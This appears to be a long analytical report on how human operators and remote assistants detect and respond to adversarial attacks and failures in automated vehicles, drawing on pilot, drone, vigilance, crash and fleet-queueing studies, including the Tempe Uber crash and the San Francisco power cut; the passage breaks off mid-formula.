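People can take a long time to notice an attack when no alarm warns them. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna, a small propeller aircraft. GPS spoofing uses false satellite signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position, speed or time. The false data led towards the wrong airport in one flight, and towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in bad weather in another. In a third,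 the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time. Beginners took 52.3 seconds, those with a private licence 46.9, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor rating 42.0. All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced students handled the attacks better and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

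Correct information was available throughout. On the flight towards the wrong airport, the moving map still showed the aircraft's true position, because the researchers could not falsify it in the simulator. On the other two flights, a backup speed indicator and the engine gauges were correct. Yet the students spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on a group of readings that consisted mainly of the primary flight display, where the false speeds and headings appeared. This figure is rough, because a researcher watched their eyes and timed them with a stopwatch, but it suggests that a correct instrument does not help a pilot who has no reason to check it. The outcomes the researchers classed as dangerous included a steep dive to regain speed that the aircraft had not lost.

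Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, explain why this kind of problem is hard. If an aircraft leaks hydraulic fluid, the pilots get a clear low-pressure warning and a checklist to follow. In an attack, they may get only ambiguous signs, with no checklist and no way of knowing which readings to trust. Gontar and colleagues draw on Grazioli's (2004) model, in which people detect deception in four steps.

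1. They notice that something conflicts with what they expected.
2. They think of possible explanations.
3. They test each explanation against what they know.
4. They combine the explanations that survive and decide whether someone is deceiving them.

A pilot who never thinks of an attack at the second step cannot confirm one at the third, however carefully she tests other explanations. The student pilots fit this description, since they all started with instrument failure as their explanation. A flag could help by alerting the pilot to a possible attack.

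Gontar and colleagues tested whether such a suggestion helps. They attacked the aircraft of one group of pilots but not another's. On one of two test flights, the air traffic controller told both groups that someone might have attacked their aircraft, so the warning was true for one group and false for the other. The researchers kept the warning vague to create uncertainty. Pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system, looked less at their basic flying instruments, and flew worse. The warning seemed to reduce several of these effects.

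Of the studies of pilots, this one is the closest to a flagged handover, although the researchers call it exploratory. A flag that named the suspect instrument might help more than the vague warning used in the study, since the pilot would know which reading to check against other sources. The reduced attention to basic instruments is a concern for cars too, because a driver trying to work out why a warning has appeared may look at the dashboard instead of the road.

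Training could also make people think of an attack. *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (2023), a report by the French and Israeli civil aviation authorities and their partners, describes an experiment with 16 airline pilots in eight two-person crews, who did not know that it concerned cyber security. Some crews took a short computer course on cyber threats and a decoy course on the rudder system. The others took only the decoy. All the crews then faced five attacks in a Boeing 737 simulator. The report calls the study qualitative because the sample was so small.

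The report lists responses open to the crews that are useful examples of cross-checking. If the controller says the aircraft is at the wrong altitude, the pilots can compare its three altimeters. If a text message gives a new weight for the aircraft, they can ask the airline's dispatcher to confirm it by text or radio. Radio seems the better choice, because the suspicious message arrived by text. If no confirmation comes, they can keep the original, higher weight, which leads to faster and safer speeds. Similarly, a driver who cannot tell whether a sign means "stop" or gives a speed limit can slow down and prepare to stop, which is usually safe either way.

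### Checking a drone's position against its camera

People in these pilot studies had to find a source of information that the attack had not altered, but Elfar, Zhu and colleagues gave their participants one in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019). At Duke University, 36 people supervised a fleet of simulated drones. A map showed each drone's reported position, which a GPS attack could falsify, and the drone's camera showed the ground at its true position. At random moments, the system prompted the operator to compare the two and say whether the reported position was correct.

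The participants made 641 such checks, in three main ways.

| What the operator compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Weighting the error rates by how often people used each method gives about 17 per cent overall. Road patterns may be the best thing to compare, but with this number of checks, a gap of about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled how operators detected attacks and found two dominant strategies. The strategies did not differ significantly in how often they led to a correct answer.

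An operator who is wrong one time in six can still provide useful evidence about whether a flag is correct. Suppose the operator's error rate is 17 per cent with or without an attack, and the operator's errors are unrelated to the detector's. In the earlier example, a flag from the detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 meant a 49 per cent chance of an attack. If the operator agreed that something was wrong, the chance would rise to about 82 per cent. If the operator saw nothing wrong, it would fall to about 16 per cent, which is still too high to ignore.

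For the detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the operator's agreement would raise the chance of an attack only from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The operator would also report a problem after about one in six false alarms. However, 0.5 per cent is above the 0.22 per cent beyond which handing over the controls was worthwhile in that example. If there is time, asking the operator a quick question could therefore help to decide whether a weak flag justifies a full takeover.

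The operator's check depends on how different the drone's actual location looks from the expected one. Elfar and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of locations and used the ratings to predict where operators would answer correctly, which can help a system choose when to ask. A drone that drifts slowly off course may show a scene very similar to the expected one, especially over plain farmland or open water. Slow drift is also hard for automatic detectors to catch, so the operator may be least reliable where automatic detection is weakest.

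The experiment also assumed that the camera feed was genuine. An attacker who falsified both the position and the video could make them agree, so comparing them would not help the operator detect the attack and could give false reassurance.

### What a driver or a remote assistant can check

The approach lights and the drone's camera were useful because the attacker had not tampered with them. A person helps most when she has an untampered source, knows which reading to doubt, and has time to check that reading against the source. Skill cannot fully replace such a source, because even an expert who sees only false information can compare it with little except her own expectations.

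When an attack affects the car's electronics, the driver's view through the windscreen is an excellent independent source of information. False GPS signals, a blurred camera or ghost objects in the camera image don't change what she sees. If the car brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in its camera image, she can see that the road is empty.

When the attacker has changed the road or a sign, the driver and the camera are looking at the same object, so her view isn't independent in the same way. But human vision rarely makes the classifier's mistake, so she can read a tampered stop sign correctly without any information that the car lacks. A convincing fake sign removes this advantage, since she and the car may both read it accurately and still be wrong. She then has to rely on context. A driver who knows the area may doubt an 85 mph sign on a 35 mph street, but a fake sign with a plausible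 limit would probably deceive her too.

A remote assistant is less able than a driver to judge the attacked input, because the vehicle's cameras may be the assistant's only view. The table compares the two for the attacks described so far. Most of its entries are inferences from the studies above, because none of those studies tested a driver or a remote assistant during a real takeover.

| Attack | Driver at the windscreen | Remote assistant with the vehicle's camera feed |
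|---|---|---|
| Tampered stop sign | Usually reads it correctly | Usually reads it correctly if the picture is clear |
| Convincing fake sign | May believe it, unless the context looks wrong | May believe it, with less context to go on |
| Dirt-like patch on the road | Sees it, but may think it is ice or harmless dirt | Sees it, but cannot feel the car pull sideways |
| Blurred camera | Sees the real road | Can tell that something is wrong, but not what is ahead |
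| Objects added to or removed from the camera image | Sees the real road | May believe the false image |
| False GPS position | Can compare the road with the car's map | Can compare the feed with the map, as the drone operators did |

A feed that shows a false scene, such as an empty junction when a cyclist is crossing it, is probably a greater danger to the assistant's judgement than subtle manipulation. The assistant would see a clear, ordinary picture and could confidently give the wrong answer. The experiments on altered photographs suggest that small changes designed to fool a classifier would rarely stop a person from recognising a stop sign, even if those changes reached the assistant's screen.

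A fleet operator could reduce that risk by giving the assistant a second source of information that does not rely on the same camera. Lidar could show whether something solid is in the road. An image of the junction from another vehicle or an earlier trip could show a sign before anyone tampered with it, but would mislead if the road authority had since changed the sign. The assistant could also ask any passenger to look out of the window.

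## How do long supervision and false alarms affect operator error?

The risk of harm when a person takes over during an attack, hₐ, rises when the driver has been supervising for a long time. It rises further if the car has driven well for months or the detector has often been wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The watcher gets little practice at the task and has to do it only when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes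 the same shift from operating the system to supervising it in drivers of Level 2 cars.

### Falling vigilance

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as time went on, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. Undemanding tasks and rare events make the decrement worse, and supervising a car on a quiet motorway involves both. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, which recorded drivers' brain activity, found that attention fell even during short periods of automation.

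*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that bored people are prone to distraction and drowsiness, and that bored drivers tend to turn to something else. A detector's alert partly helps, because hearing a chime takes less vigilance than spotting a tampered sign. But when the detector misses an attack, no chime sounds, and a Level 2 car depends on the driver's vigilance.

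### Relying on a car that usually works

People also watch a system less closely when it has given them little reason to worry, a tendency known as automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a US National Transportation Safety Board crash report that draws on their review, describes complacency as insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It is weaker in simple tasks and stronger when failures are rare, so an operator is more likely to miss a failure in a reliable system than in an unreliable one.

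Making a car more reliable helps less if its supervisor becomes complacent and misses more of the remaining failures. The rate of uncaught failures is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. As an invented example, suppose a car fails once in 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of failures, which leaves one uncaught failure in 10,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable but the supervisor becomes complacent and misses half of its failures, the rate of uncaught failures only halves, to one in 20,000 miles. A successful adversarial attack is also a failure that the supervisor has to catch, and it may be the first they have ever seen.

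Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, measured the attention of seven people acting as safety drivers on real streets in Sydney. Together they completed 25 laps. An infrared camera recorded the direction of each person's head, and software compared this with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians around the car, mainly at a busy T-junction. All seven paid regular attention on the first lap, but four fell into the low-attention group on the second, and only two stayed attentive throughout.

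The decline was fast, but the study had only seven participants and no comparison with ordinary driving. Head direction is also a rough guide to attention. The software counted parked cars among the objects to look at, and someone on a second lap may sensibly ignore a parked car she has already seen.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Although no adversarial input was involved, the case is relevant because the fallback was a paid safety driver, and she was not watching the road.

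NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and its cabin camera.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian, whom it classifies as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The safety driver looks up |
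| 0.02 s | She begins to steer |

Her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she had spent nearly a third of it looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

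The system did not brake for the pedestrian, partly because of false alarms. Uber had designed it to suppress braking in a possible emergency. This reduced needless stops but relied more heavily on the safety driver, whose attention Uber rarely checked, to intervene. Emergency braking was available only if it would prevent a crash altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

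The safety driver's record was unremarkable. She had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. The rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Uber seldom checked the cabin video, although its few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators using their phones. In autumn 2017, it also removed the second operator from its test vehicles.

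The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That seems a fair description of how she came to feel safe watching a programme. But she also broke a clear rule, and an experiment on unintentional inattention can't show how often people break such rules.

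### Missing rare targets

People who are looking carefully still miss things that seldom appear. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did. They also decided much faster that no tool was there when tools were rare.

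People can miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

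The same effect occurs with road hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in either 50 or 4 per cent of clips. When drivers received feedback after each clip, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often in the 4 per cent condition. In an experiment with even rarer hazards, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

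Some of these misses are hasty button presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people respond too fast when targets are rare and can correct many of the errors if given the chance. In the dashcam experiments, allowing corrections cut the rise in misses for the most dangerous hazards from 12 to 6 percentage points. A remote assistant could have a button for taking back an answer, but a driver approaching a junction has no time to use one.

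The rare-target effect also applies to flagged inputs if the operator must decide whether each flag is real. In the earlier example, a flag from the detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate had about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a real attack, so an operator checking those flags would be looking for something as rare as the game's rarest items. About half of the flags from the one-in-100,000 detector were real, which is close to the condition in which Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed only 7 per cent of targets. The false alarm rate may therefore change how well the same operator judges an attacked sign, even if she answers every request. The difference would probably be smaller than in those studies, because a tampered stop sign is easier to read than a heap of transparent photographs.

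### Responding after many false alarms

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, alarms in safety-critical work are often false because designers set thresholds low to miss as few critical events as possible. Operators who get many false alarms may then trust the system less, respond more slowly, or stop responding, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

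Most collision warnings in cars are false because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and colleagues write that experience with other technologies confirms that drivers dislike false warnings, and that factors like this can make a technically good alarm less effective. Drivers may learn to discount an alarm, so carmakers cannot judge it by its detection rate alone.

In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) tested how drivers respond when alarms become less reliable. Forty people drove a simulator while doing sums on a screen inside the car. Each made one drive with 24 true warnings and 8 false ones, and another with 8 true and 24 false. When most warnings were false, correct responses to a car approaching fast from behind fell from 86 to 58 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulator could not clearly score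 a fifth of those events. Response times to frontal collisions and lane departures hardly changed.

The drivers reacted to a larger share of false alarms, which is more surprising because the cry-wolf effect would lead one to expect them to ignore more. They braked hard, swerved or accelerated in 39.3 per cent of false alarms, up from 1.7 per cent. Because there were also more false alarms, needless manoeuvres rose from one in every seven drives to roughly nine per drive. The drivers also overestimated their ability to recognise a false alarm. If the same happened with flags for adversarial inputs, a poor detector would raise h₀, the risk in a needless takeover, which has a particularly large effect on whether handovers are worthwhile.

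Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that false alarms could cancel the benefit of a warning. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam videos that all contained a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side it was on. Beeps half a second before the hazard began made them about 0.4 seconds faster, even though the system missed one hazard in five. In the second experiment, with 48 new participants, half of the videos were harmless, and some of those had beeps too. The warnings then gave no measurable benefit, whether 80 or 50 per cent of them were correct. Flags for rare attacks would be correct much less often than these warnings.

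These participants had nothing else to do and located 93 per cent of hazards, so the beeps could not help much. Song and Wolfe review other simulator studies in which imperfect warnings still made drivers brake sooner, and drivers complied about equally at different false alarm rates. They suggest that the number of false alarms may explain why their results differ, since their participants heard at least 20 in a session and those in several of the other studies heard eight or fewer. Police crash data also show that forward collision warnings reduce crashes, although most of those warnings don't precede a near-collision.

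Drivers may find a flag on a road sign harder to tolerate than a collision warning. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which the driver cannot connect with anything on the road, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a real situation that she does not consider dangerous. A driver who sees a car braking ahead knows what set off a collision warning, but she may not know why a chime sounded near an ordinary-looking stop sign, even when the flag is correct. If the car displayed its reading of the sign, as suggested earlier, she could dismiss a false alarm quickly.

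### Why a more sensitive detector can prevent less harm

Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes a trade-off in collision warnings. Earlier warnings give the driver more time but produce more needless alerts, which reduce trust. A detector's threshold involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, 100 of ten million encounters with signs are attacks. A takeover cuts the risk of a crash during an attack from 0.5 to 0.1, and each needless takeover adds a risk of 0.0009. Suppose that drivers respond to 90 per cent of flags when the threshold is high and 60 per cent when it is low, and that the car carries on if the driver does not respond.

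| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100,000 |
| Response rate | 90% | 60% |
| Attacks in which the driver takes over | 72 | 57 |
| Crashes prevented | 29 | 23 |
| Extra crashes from needless takeovers | 0.1 | 54 |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more attacks but prevents six fewer crashes, before counting any harm from false alarms. Drivers would have to respond to at least 76 per cent of flags to prevent as many crashes as with the high threshold. In the decision rule, hₐ on flagged attacks is 0.14 with the high threshold and 0.26 with the low one, although the drivers are equally skilled once they act.

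The response rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for this kind of flag. If a driver passes 20 signs a day, a 1 per cent false alarm rate means one false alarm every five days. Laboratory participants hear dozens in an hour, so they may learn to discount alarms much faster than car owners would. Discounting also does some good, because if drivers had responded to every flag from the sensitive detector, needless takeovers would have caused 90 extra crashes instead of 54.

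### Which remedies work?

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after the Tempe crash, it put two people in each vehicle and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight, but it had no data on how much they improved performance.

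Camera monitoring has the clearest link to what went wrong. A chime that sounded after several seconds of looking away might have come too late for the safety driver's last glance at her phone, but her 26.5-second look away would have triggered one, and a supervisor would have known about it. A camera is less useful when a driver looks at the road but fails to register what is there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which recording people on video improved their searching overall but did not reduce the rare-target effect.

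Shorter shifts probably reduce fatigue, but much of the loss of vigilance comes within 15 minutes, long before a break at two hours. The Tempe safety driver had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened, and investigators ruled out fatigue as a factor. Having two operators switch roles often might fit the vigilance research better than limiting their hours.

Evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for these misses and only one worked. Having two people search together did not help, though Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which it did. The case for a two-person crew is stronger in a test vehicle, because a colleague in the next seat discourages the driver from watching television and can take over the note-taking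 that otherwise draws the driver's eyes from the road.

The remedy that worked for Wolfe's group was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, although this also increased false alarms. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested a version of this method on 102 students, who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. Adding 50 staged targets to 250 ordinary trials improved detection of the real ones, with no significant rise in false alarms. The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and it was largest for targets that resembled the staged ones.

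Practice with staged attacks has a serious limit. A remote assistant who regularly sees staged pictures of stickered stop signs may get better at noticing stickers but no better at noticing a false position signal or an attack that nobody has thought of. Staged tests are at least easy to give to assistants, who can answer them while no vehicle is waiting. For a driver, a staged takeover on a public road carries the same risk as a false alarm, so practice belongs in a simulator or on a test track. People respond faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, but that does not show whether a simulator session still helps months later. Staged trials are also not clearly better than adding a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

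Graded alerts reduce the number of flags that require action. A weak flag might only make the car slow slightly and display its reading of the sign, while a strong one would also sound a chime. A research plan from the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, proposed giving drivers later or gentler collision warnings when they were already watching the car ahead. A car with a cabin camera could adjust its flags in the same way. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a study of brain activity during partially automated driving, offers some support for using messages to keep drivers engaged between alarms. Giving each danger its own sound seems to achieve little. Cummings and colleagues found that drivers responded equally fast, in about 1.08 seconds, to four distinct alarms and to a single general one. Any gain from grading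 would therefore have to come mainly from interrupting drivers less often.

Trained operators under supervision may do better than the students and ordinary drivers tested in many of these experiments. The short takeover times of manufacturers' test drivers on real roads suggest this, as do the two people in Sydney who stayed attentive on every lap. Employers can also select for the ability, if individual differences predict who will find rare targets. But expertise alone is weak protection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent among radiologists and 95 per cent among baggage screeners. The Tempe safety driver was trained and experienced, but nobody was checking on her. The case for human fallback is therefore strongest in fleets that monitor their operators continuously and act on what they find. A carmaker can't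 select its customers or seat a colleague beside them, but it can keep the false alarm rate low and stop the automation from engaging again for a driver who keeps looking away.

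## What happens when many vehicles ask for help at once?

A fleet operator can supervise its remote assistants more closely than a carmaker can supervise its customers, but each assistant serves many vehicles. Unlike a car with a driver in the seat, a robotaxi has to wait until an assistant is free, and that wait uses up part of the time budget. The wait is usually short because vehicles tend to need help at different times, but it can become very long when one event confuses hundreds of them at once.

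### What the vehicle sends and what the assistant decides

Aurora (2026) and six other operators described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Markey. Typically, when a vehicle's software can't confidently interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure, the vehicle sends an assistant its camera views with a question or a plan to approve. At Motional, the car stops first, and the assistant may approve its plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's assistants can see the robotaxi's planned actions. Waymo's agents do anything from checking that a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

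In nearly all these fleets, the driving software stays in control and checks each suggestion against current sensor data before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that held off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car works at only 2 mph, and as of February the company had used it only in training.

In February, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty at any time, working in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Each agent answers one request and then returns to a pool, rather than watching particular cars, and the next request may come from a car in another city. The software matches each request with an agent certified for that type of task, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer any given request.

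According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Transmission accounts for very little of that time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the company and the direction. Such delays can make remote steering dangerous, but they matter much less when a stationary car needs a yes or no. The request rate would be more useful for predicting queues, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo says only that requests per mile are falling and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

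Investigators have documented one case in which a remote assistant gave a clearly wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted an assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

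The car had already stopped correctly, so the human answer made the outcome worse. Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The incident still shows a weakness in the assurance that software will reject bad advice. Software can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it has little basis for rejecting a human's answer to a question it referred because its own answer was uncertain. The Austin case supports the argument by Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the robotaxi and its assistant should be judged as one system.

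### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

The best evidence on simultaneous requests comes from a power outage in San Francisco, not an attack. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks an assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits in place for an answer.

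Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes other details from the city's emergency services.

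| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals begin to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
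| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of these. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff were busy. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

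Waymo's phone line for emergency services also backed up. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog by itself. The 7,000 crossings over 11 hours averaged fewer than 11 a minute. If every car had asked for confirmation, the requests had arrived evenly, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, six assistants could have kept up. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer to answer, or run into some other obstacle. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have been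 to blame. He had seen such systems elsewhere in the industry, and they can make delays compound. He called his explanation speculation, and Waymo has not published the request rates that would settle the matter.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would happen in an earthquake. Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. Its representatives were more apologetic at a city hearing in March, and took full responsibility for the communication gaps on the evening of the event.

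Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company's director of product management explains that cars in a marked region do not need to contact an assistant at dark signals. Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

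These changes should prevent a repeat of the same jam. They may help less with a jam that has an unfamiliar cause, such as smoke, flooding or false sensor readings, because the alert and the regional marking apply only to dark signals. Dropping the confirmation also removes a check that might have caught some mistakes. Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution in its early deployment, which seems reasonable for a small fleet. But a rule of "ask if in doubt" becomes riskier as the fleet grows, even if each car's behaviour stays the same.

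Waymo's fleet is growing. In August, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved its expansion into more of the state after asking how it would protect riders during major disruptions (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). September was Waymo's busiest month in California, with about 51,000 driverless rides a day (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

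### How a rise in requests becomes a jam

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and that an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer each. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8.3 assistants busy. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently, gives an average wait of about 1.4 seconds with 12 assistants and 34 seconds with nine.

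Now suppose something prompts every vehicle to send six requests an hour. A hundred requests arrive each minute, but the 12 assistants answer only 24, so the backlog grows by about 76 a minute.

The queue grows more slowly as vehicles stop, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. About 480 of the 1,000 vehicles are stopped after ten minutes, and the number eventually levels off at about 760. The 240 still moving then send 24 requests a minute, the most the assistants can handle. A vehicle that joins the queue at this point waits about 32 minutes. Even if the cause then disappears and each moving vehicle goes back to one request an hour, the queue takes about another hour to clear.

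A backlog can start with much less than a sixfold rise in requests. Twelve assistants can answer 1,440 requests an hour, so a rise of just over 44 per cent is enough. If the average answering time rose from 30 to 44 seconds, a backlog would start with no extra requests.

The example also supports Koopman's criticism. Most of the jam forms within 20 minutes, but Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged. The comparison is rough because many of Waymo's requests don't make the car wait, and only those that do can cause this kind of jam.

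A detector for adversarial inputs could produce such a load without any attack. If each vehicle passes 100 signs an hour and the detector falsely flags 1 per cent of them, each vehicle sends one request an hour, as in the quiet version of the example. If low sun or heavy rain raised the false alarm rate to 6 per cent across a city, the requests would create the jam. The formula for the average wait fails here because the false alarms have a common cause, as flags in neighbouring camera frames do.

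### When an attacker wants to be detected

If a vehicle stops and waits for an assistant every time its detector flags an input, an attacker could cause harm by triggering flags on purpose. The input would not have to fool the classifier, and a more sensitive detector would make the attacker's task easier. Detection research mostly assumes that attackers want to avoid being flagged.

The attack could also harm vehicles the attacker didn't target. Their requests would wait in the same queue, including those about real hazards or a second, more dangerous attack. If cities share a pool of assistants, a surge in one city could slow responses in another. Assistants might also hurry and make more mistakes.

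*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* shows that small changes to an input can manipulate a deferral rule into choosing the wrong decision-maker. The paper also proposes a way of training the rule to resist this. The rule, or rejector, gives each decision-maker j a score r(x, j) for an input x, and passes the input to whichever has the highest score. The machine itself is one of the decision-makers. For each training example, the method adds up the following quantity over all of them and tries to make the total small:

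τⱼ × [ Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν × max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖ ]

- Φ is an ordinary training loss, which is small when j has the highest score by a clear margin. The constant ρ adjusts the size of that margin.
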